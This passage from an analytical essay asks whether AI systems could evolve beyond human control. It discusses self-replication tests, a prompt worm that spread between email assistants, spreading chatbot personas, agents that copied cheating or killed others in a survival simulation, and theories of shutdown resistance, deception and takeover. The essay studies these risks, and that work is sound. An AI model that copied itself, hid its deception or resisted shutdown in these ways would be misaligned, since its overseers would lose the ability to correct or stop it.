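Their main recommendation is central human control of AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN release describes as "absolute and complete". They would require human approval before a system could deploy or host itself, and would have developers track adapters and merged models as if they were genetic material. They also want routine tests for deception, so that deceptive variants do worse. Central control is hard to reconcile with published weights, because once anyone can download a model, no authority can count the copies or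 approve each one.

### Boudry's answers

Boudry accepts a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close uncontrolled evolution is. He replied to them in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. A condensed version, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared as a letter in the *Proceedings* in July.

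He denies that selecting for intelligence must loosen human control. He points out that developers have made chess programs stronger for decades, and a program that can beat any grandmaster is no harder to switch off than its predecessors. This is a fair answer to the claim that a wish to dominate comes automatically with ability. It is a weaker answer to Müller and colleagues, because skill at chess would not help a program escape, but skill at programming and finding flaws in software might.

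Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich imagined a single breeder, whereas published models have thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors who each select for something different. Boudry answers that people domesticated most species this way, and that no central program produced medieval crops or dog breeds. Having many breeders with different tastes should also make it less likely that all AI systems evolve toward the same selfish type.

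That seems right for most traits. But every lineage benefits from being easy to copy and hard to remove, whatever its breeders want from it. GPT-4o's users had no shared plan, yet their attachment to the model made it harder to retire. Boudry would call this a familiar problem of human tastes, like the appeal of cigarettes. He attributes AI systems that people tune for addiction or attack to human wrongdoers, not to blind evolution. His classification is sound, but it does little for the people these systems harm.

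Boudry also expects people to cope if some AI systems do go feral. His reasons are that computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones. The comparison with parasites depends on whether feral AI systems would need people to survive, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies out, while a competitor for the same resources can survive without its rivals. Boudry notes one exception, that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction, and he attributes this to humans being uniquely intelligent. He adds that feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems as well as people, and much would depend on whether the feral or the domesticated systems were more capable.

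### The authors' reply

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argued that because society could collapse, regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also held that breeders of complex AI systems can judge these systems only by their outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

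In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds to both points. He argues that precaution also does harm, since opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution and opposition to genetically modified rice left children without vitamin A. On outward behavior, he repeats his point about breeders who knew nothing of DNA. This second answer misses part of the objection. A breeder can tolerate the occasional dog that bites, but one failure of a very capable AI system might be disastrous, and, as calculated earlier, a system that misbehaves once in a hundred times can easily pass repeated tests.

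Müller and colleagues disagree most sharply with Boudry about deception. They argue that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. They have learned from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a treacherous machine continues the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, he says, deceivers benefit from deception even when they are unaware of it, as a moth is unaware of what its wings look like. He sees no such benefit for a language model, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

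This is in tension with another of Boudry's points. He is reassured that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which lowers the fitness of deceptive models. But companies can retrain only the models whose deception they notice. If they leave the others alone, the survival of a model's traits does depend on how well it deceives.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They think this copying allows evolution to begin, though they don't regard it as a product of evolution.

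### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests that measures the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing them on other machines, and staying on those machines. The first version, from April 2025, had 86 tasks in 20 families. UK AISI tested five leading models on it in a sealed environment, with simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible.

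The models could start machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract model weights when security was simple. They struggled to pass computing providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when UK AISI used the hardest version of each. UK AISI concluded that none of the five models was a credible threat, although they were improving rapidly.

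UK AISI found that several of these skills had improved by the third quarter of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the success rate on self-replication tests rising from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, by BABL AI, says models had also become more successful at identity checks, so an obstacle from a few months earlier was already weakening. All of these results came from simplified settings.

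These tests are better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one. As UK AISI explains, a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes them all might still fail to put them together. If a model had a 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, and those chances were independent, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. With 20 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, if nobody noticed the failures and stopped it.

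Müller and colleagues cite two studies that tested the whole process. Xudong Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of 32 AI systems managed to create a running copy of themselves. Some of the models were small enough to run on a personal computer. This mostly tested whether a system could install software on a machine it could already use, which is easier than gaining access to a new one. In a 2026 study by Air and colleagues, which began to test the harder task, language models copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine.

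In October 2026 Anthropic published results for the complete sequence. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could replicate end to end in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. According to KSL's version of the story, Anthropic's experiments also suggested that small models might be months from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

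Household devices would make the first requirement easier to meet. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips can run in few places, and the owner of the chips will probably notice. There are far more television boxes that a smaller model could run on, and few people check what theirs is doing. *Evolvable AI* states that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. Six months later that was no longer a safe assumption, at least where defenses are weak. No comparable test shows how long such copies would last against people looking for them.

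### Whether they tend to

UK AISI tested models that researchers had asked to do these things. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found more of the skills that precede autonomous behavior but no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behavior. However, Pan and colleagues described some cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to, in situations the researchers had set up.

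*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, a 2025 study by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, tested survival behavior directly. The study adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures gather sugar on a grid, by having language models play the creatures. Each agent used up energy and died when it had none left, but the researchers did not tell it to survive. It could gather more energy, share it, attack other agents or reproduce.

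When energy was plentiful, the agents reproduced and shared. When it was very scarce, agents based on several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, killed others for their energy. Attack rates in the strongest models rose above 80%. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. All of them did so when the route was safe, but only 33% did when it ran through deadly poison, and many gave up the task to stay alive.

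Selection in the simulation did not shape these agents, because their weights never changed. Their behavior came from their training, which included a vast amount of writing by and about creatures that want to live. "Reproducing" meant choosing an option in a game, which is very different from moving weights between computers. Boudry's explanation fits the results well. A model placed in a story about starvation may simply act as characters in such stories do.

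Whether he is right makes little difference to selection, as with the robot programs that wanted copies of themselves. If an AI system with access to real computers copied itself because it was acting out a fear of death, the acting would spread as well as a sincere fear would.

People can also give an AI system the tendency to copy itself. A computer virus spreads because its author wrote it to, even though it has no wish to. Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will at some point reproduce in the wild, by accident or because malicious people release them. His remark that a language model given no task will sit there until the end of time is true, but it is little reassurance when someone could give the model the task of copying itself.

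### Prompts and personas that spread

Text can spread from one AI model to another while the models' weights stay where they are, and this has already happened.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a message that spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory. An assistant that read the message repeated it in its own emails, which other assistants then read, so no person had to be fooled into forwarding it. The message had heredity, because each copy closely resembled the last. But it spread without evolving, because it had almost no useful variation. The researchers had written it, and most garbled versions would presumably have stopped working.

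Some chatbot personas have spread through their users rather than by copying themselves. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected examples, many from Reddit, of personas that talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. These personas became common in the spring of 2025, mostly in conversations with GPT-4o. Some users posted texts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, including chatbots made by other companies, and some campaigned for AI rights on the personas' behalf.

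These personas varied, and some must have attracted more followers than others, but it is doubtful that they met the condition of heredity. Two of them might resemble each other because one user copied the other's text, which would count as heredity, or because GPT-4o tended to produce that sort of character for anyone who steered a conversation in that direction, which would not. A researcher could check by starting new conversations with the same model from several of the posted texts and seeing whether each resulting persona resembled its own source text more than the others.

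Agents can also inherit behavior by imitating one another. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheating even though nobody passed on a prompt designed to spread.

| Case | Variation | Heredity | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message between email assistants | Almost none | Yes | Not shown |
| Chatbot personas | Yes | Uncertain | Likely, but unmeasured |
| Cheating among agents | Yes, since some cheated and some didn't | Yes, by imitation | Not shown over generations |
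| Models copying themselves in tests | None needed | Yes, usually exact | Not tested |

The personas come closest to uncontrolled evolution, because nobody decided which ones spread. They were also fragile, because each depended on people willing to post the persona's texts and on a model that a company ran, and OpenAI could retire the main model they ran on from ChatGPT.

### When copying becomes evolution

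The evolutionary biologist Rainey describes how a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish became independent lineages that can pass from one animal to another. They began as ordinary body cells, escaped the controls that govern such cells, and have evolved on their own ever since. Most tumors, by contrast, die with their host. An escaped AI system could die out or become an independent lineage, depending on whether its copies kept finding new computers to run on and passing on useful changes.

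Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for this directly. They would ask five things about an AI agent and the software around it:

1. Can it create copies or new instances of itself?
2. Do its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist from one version to the next?
3. Does anything vary them, such as retraining, merging or self-modification?
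4. Does anything select among the results, such as user engagement, market performance or success at avoiding removal?
5. Can it act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account?

The middle three properties restate Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The list is useful because a system can have four of the properties and lack the fifth. An ordinary commercial agent may have memory, updates, customers and a browser, yet be unable to start a copy of itself. Giving it a cloud account with a budget would add that ability without making the model more intelligent.

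Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised. They would also require developers to keep records of each lineage, be able to revoke variants, and test shutdown under unfamiliar conditions. These rules constrain only developers who follow them, so they would do little to stop someone who has downloaded a model and wants it to spread.

Human control of computers remains the strongest check for now. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people cannot control which successors an AI system proposes, but they control its fitness because they decide which successors to run. This assumption holds as long as no AI system runs without permission. If an AI system obtained its own computers, its fitness would depend on whatever helped it survive and copy itself, as it did for the programs in Tierra.

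### Whether this would be a major transition

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used the term "major transitions" for the rare occasions when life reorganized itself at a deeper level, such as when single cells formed multicellular bodies. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another major transition. They name two thresholds that AI hasn't crossed, since people still maintain the machines and limit how freely AI systems can evolve.

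Brooks is more reserved. The growth in complexity, the new ways of storing information and the teams of agents that work as a unit resemble earlier transitions, but he notes that ordinary evolution produces the same things on a smaller scale. An entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as a transition for him, as would a partnership between people and machines so close that the pair became a new kind of individual.

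*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) separates changes in how life stores information from changes that also create a new unit of selection. To become such a unit, humans and AI would have to reproduce as a pair. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways they might be drawn together.

In the first case, AI systems last and change but leave no offspring, which is roughly how he sees today's language models. They affect human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live, but they don't form a new individual. In the second, AI systems reproduce as independent lineages and enter partnerships with people, as root bacteria do with legumes. Like other mutualisms, these partnerships would need protection against cheats. In the third, each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents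 used. The pairing of person and machine would then have its own parents and offspring, and selection could act on it.

The third route would be slow because it runs at the pace of human generations. AI lineages that copied themselves freely would go through an enormous number of generations before the first such child grew up. This route also looks the gentlest, and Rainey thinks it could go unnoticed because people would still see the AI as a tool.

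He doesn't expect people to control the result just because they started it. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes, while the microbe they joined gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. People could end up like mitochondria, necessary but subordinate.

A version of this could happen sooner in business. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system contained all of a company's routines, training and decisions, its owners could copy that system into a new company and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition would favor the systems whose descendant companies were most successful. Rainey expects that such companies would choose and keep employees partly for how well they followed the AI's routines, in which case the people would be selected for docility.

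## Whether selection persists through an intelligence explosion

Companies built around an AI system would evolve at the pace of business. An intelligence explosion could happen much faster, and AI systems would design their own successors, as they have already begun to do. If the first of these systems had evolved and had the sort of values that worried Chalmers, whether their descendants kept those values would depend on how accurately each generation passed them on and whether the systems had rivals.

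### How fast a trait could spread

Suppose that one AI system in a thousand puts its own spread first, and that this gives it the same 1% advantage per generation as in the earlier example about Hendrycks' argument. The others outnumber such systems 999 to 1 at the start, so the two groups are equal after n generations, where

1.01ⁿ = 999

This gives n ≈ 694 generations, so the change takes about seven centuries at one generation a year, or nearly two years at one a day. Hendrycks expects AI generations to last only minutes.

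Faster generations don't make selection stronger, however, and an intelligence explosion might not involve many of them. If each system were 10% more intelligent than its designer, about 48 generations would raise intelligence a hundredfold (if such a scale makes sense). In that time, the systems with the 1% advantage would grow from 0.10% of the population to 0.16%. To reach half the population, they would need an advantage of more than 15% per generation. Weak selection has time to matter only if each generation gains little intelligence, or if AI systems keep competing after the explosion.

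AI systems might improve themselves rather than wait for selection. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, when learning is fast enough relative to selection, populations whose members direct their own search for improvements reach a demanding target in the fewest generations on average, and populations that rely on selection alone take the longest. Learning also makes competing lineages more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. But these populations are adapting their behavior, and a system could copy a rival's tactics without adopting its goals.

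Deliberate redesign can also weaken heredity, since a successful AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris replaces biology's small, roughly reversible mutations with a branching tree of designs in which no program recurs. In this model, a lineage's prospects depend on its geometric average growth over many generations. A lineage that quadruples in one generation and halves in the next grows by an average factor of 1.41 per generation, so a lineage that grows by a factor of 1.5 every generation eventually overtakes it.

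Harris proves that fitness need not rise in such a tree and can even fall to zero. But fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay just like it. Selection can therefore survive self-design if some exact copying continues.

### Why an AI system might keep its goals

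AI systems might have their own reasons to copy their values faithfully. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would protect its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome by how much the system wants it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he imagined a system that loves books and meets an arsonist, who suggests that it burn them instead. The system judges the suggestion by its current goals, so it sees becoming a book burner as a disaster. By the same reasoning, an AI that loves books has good reason to design successors that love them too.

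Omohundro allows a few exceptions, including one arising from conflict that he credits to Carl Shulman. A system that adds a desire for revenge to its goals, and lets its rivals see it, gives them a reason not to attack, even though taking revenge would leave the system worse off. Competition could thus lead AI systems to change their own values without any selection.

A system that wants to pass on its goals may still fail. An exact copy would share its goals but be no more intelligent, and a system that designs a more capable mind faces much the same problem that people face with AI. Chalmers adds that the system might have to rush, for instance if saving the world required a powerful successor immediately.

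If each generation has a 99% chance of passing its values on intact, and lineages never recover lost values, about 37% of lineages (0.99¹⁰⁰) will still have their original values after 100 generations. If the chance is 99.9%, about 90% will.

| Chance that a generation passes its values on intact | Lineages with the original values after 100 generations | After 694 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.1% |
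| 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 93% |

Over an explosion of 48 generations, 99% copying accuracy per generation would leave 38% of lineages with altered values, while a 1% selective advantage would have almost no effect. Inaccurate copying is therefore a bigger threat to values than weak selection in a short explosion. The errors wouldn't necessarily make the systems more selfish, but even values that were neutral about human existence would be bad.

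Perfect copying would end this drift but not selection, since heredity is one of Lewontin's conditions for selection. Each lineage would keep its goals, but the proportions of the lineages would change. The one system in a thousand that puts its own spread first would also pass that trait on perfectly, and its descendants would still make up half the population after 694 generations.

A system that becomes able to protect its values would protect whatever values it has at that point. If uncontrolled selection produced the system, the values it acquired that way would last. Designers who want the system to be deferential have to make it so before then. Lo and Zhao similarly urge people to set up rewards for helpful AI while they can still influence how it evolves.

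### One dominant system or many rivals

Selection needs competitors, so it would stop if one AI system or one government controlled everything. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thought this might be the only way to stop it. He considered a future in which people run emulations of their minds on computers and can copy them almost instantly. Emulations that buy most of their skills from specialist programs, or that do nothing but work, might be more productive than those that make time for love, art and conversation. They could then take over even if nobody wanted the result, and some of the minds that replaced ours might not be conscious. Bostrom argued only that nobody has strong grounds for ruling this out.

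He thought trying to prevent such minds from arising would be futile. Error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental modules would still produce unexpected minds. Some people alive today would also gladly make as many copies of themselves as they could.

Bostrom preferred to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing minds that enjoy life. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Countries that foresaw this might drop the policy before falling behind. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that includes its own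 means of enforcement.

If an AI system became a singleton, it would no longer face pressure toward selfishness, but this would not remove any selfish values it already had. If the system had evolved in a world without humans, it would have no competitors to give it a reason to care about humans. An AI might well try to become a singleton. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a superintelligence would prefer to share the world with as few other superintelligences as possible, because sharing the universe would leave it with fewer resources.

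*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes what might happen in a society of AI systems if no single one came to dominate. Systems that want computing resources get more of them than systems that want other things, so they spread while the others die out. Soon nearly every member wants resources above all. They refrain from hostility only when it wouldn't benefit them, much as countries now mostly compete through trade because modern war harms both sides too much. If the society kept turning more matter into computers, Hutter thinks, people outside it could probably only flee. He adds that a tightly regulated society, or a world with a single mind from the outset, might be more peaceful.

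Hutter is too quick to infer AI systems' values from the resources they gather. Like the music-loving AI in the discussion of Hendrycks, a system that cared about people could compete on equal terms by putting off helping them. But this would not help anyone who needed food and electricity in the meantime.

People would have some protection as long as AI systems needed them. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages that can't recover from failures without human help never drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population weakens the lineages too. An intelligence explosion would probably end that dependence.

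Rivalry also affects whether AI systems that are indifferent to people would attack them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI unsure of winning has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. Let p be its chance of winning, and let W, L and C be the values it places on victory, defeat and cooperation. Fighting is worthwhile only if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

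If victory is worth 100 to an AI, defeat 0 and cooperation 40, fighting is better than cooperating only if the AI has more than a 40% chance of winning. If people raise the value of cooperation to 90, it needs more than a 90% chance. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands people can easily meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap in value between cooperation and victory. This is sensible advice for the first such systems, but it might not work for long in a society like Hutter's, where an easily satisfied system would stop gathering resources and lose ground to systems that kept gathering them.

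In a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman argued that because copies of a program are close relatives, selection would favor "software superorganisms", groups whose members sacrifice themselves for the whole, as bees do for a colony. Such groups might be better at overriding human values, but they might also help solve global coordination problems. Bostrom describes controlling evolution as one such problem.

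### What evolution adds to instrumental convergence

Omohundro expects a robot whose only goal is to play chess to resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. He also expects it to steal resources. Both are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any goal. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, people could then predict some of what an AI would do without knowing its ultimate goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that AI systems will acquire a drive to survive mainly as a means to other goals, although people might also build one in, perhaps to make a machine more humanlike.

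If this is right, an AI could resist shutdown without having evolved. Evolution could still add a desire to survive for its own sake, which would matter when a better successor became available. The chess robot should accept replacement by a stronger player with the same goal. A system that valued its own survival would have a reason to refuse, and it might not design a successor at all. Chalmers thinks that motives are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and he gives this sort of reluctance as an example.

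Selection wouldn't necessarily favor such a desire, though. A copy can help its lineage by shutting down, as a member of one of Shulman's superorganisms might. An evolved AI could care more about its lineage than about itself, which would make it especially keen to design successors.

Some writers expect that AI won't want to survive for its own sake unless it evolves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI has no inner drive to maintain itself because natural selection has not shaped it to survive, and that its preferences come from human writing. In the Human Progress essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Boudry also expects AI to have no survival instinct unless it evolves by blind natural selection.

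Evolution could also make an AI indifferent to humans. Instrumental convergence explains why an AI might want the land and electricity that people use, but not why it would be willing to take them.

### Critics of instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that power may help an AI reach its goals without the AI pursuing it, let alone pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him reach many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that the leading arguments don't show that an AI would pursue power that far. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that staying on might serve one of an AI's goals but conflict with its goals as a whole, for instance if it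 also wants to do as people ask.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the case for power-seeking by counting possible preferences. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and choose between two other states. Shutdown comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes, so most rankings favor staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result.

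Thorstad replies that an AI acts on the preferences it has, not on every rearrangement of them. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most AIs would go there and stay. So either the danger has an easy solution, or we can learn little about what an AI will do by counting states. Hutter offers a counterexample to the idea that every intelligent agent would want to live. He thinks even an ideally intelligent reward maximizer would probably kill itself if its upbringing had convinced it that it would go to heaven.

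*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that another critic, Dmitri Gallow, finds a bias toward preserving one's desires and toward choices that leave more choices open later, but no such bias toward survival. Gallow would give no better than even odds that an agent's choices will promote its survival. Goal preservation, which would keep evolved values in place, therefore seems better supported than a general drive to survive.

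Evolution would weaken some of these objections. Turner's counting gives every ranking equal weight, and Thorstad is right that real AI systems don't get their preferences at random. But uncontrolled selection would favor some rankings over others, because systems that preferred to shut down before reproducing would leave fewer successors. It could also eliminate the kind of scruple that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks, if the scruple hindered reproduction without any offsetting benefit. A designer who controlled selection could instead favor systems that accept shutdown. Thorstad's doubts are therefore more convincing about AI that people have trained or bred than about AI that evolved without human control.

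### Hume and Kant on evolved values

Omohundro's argument that an AI would preserve its goals depends on the AI having no reason to find fault with them. This fits Hume's view that intelligence doesn't determine values. Chalmers leans toward that view but isn't certain of it. If Hume is right, a superintelligence could keep the values that evolution gave its ancestors. It might go on fearing shutdown even if it knew exactly why it did, just as people still like sugar when they know why they like it.

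Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If he was right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, a superintelligence might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. It might notice that survival mattered to it only because systems that cared about survival had left more copies, and decide that this was no reason to care. Chalmers thinks later systems might then have better values than earlier ones, but people would find it harder to constrain those values. An AI that could reject selfishness through reasoning could also reject the deference its designers had selected for.

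Chalmers gives several reasons not to rely on Kant's view. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a very intelligent machine might not have that kind of rationality. Intelligence could also influence values without making them more moral.

Kant's view offers the most hope if there is a singleton. A system without rivals that came to see its evolved values as irrational could give them up at no risk. In a society like Hutter's, a system that had decided to treat people well would have to spend resources on them, and rivals that had not could overtake it. Reason would protect people there only if nearly all the competitors decided the same, or if those that did could restrain the rest.
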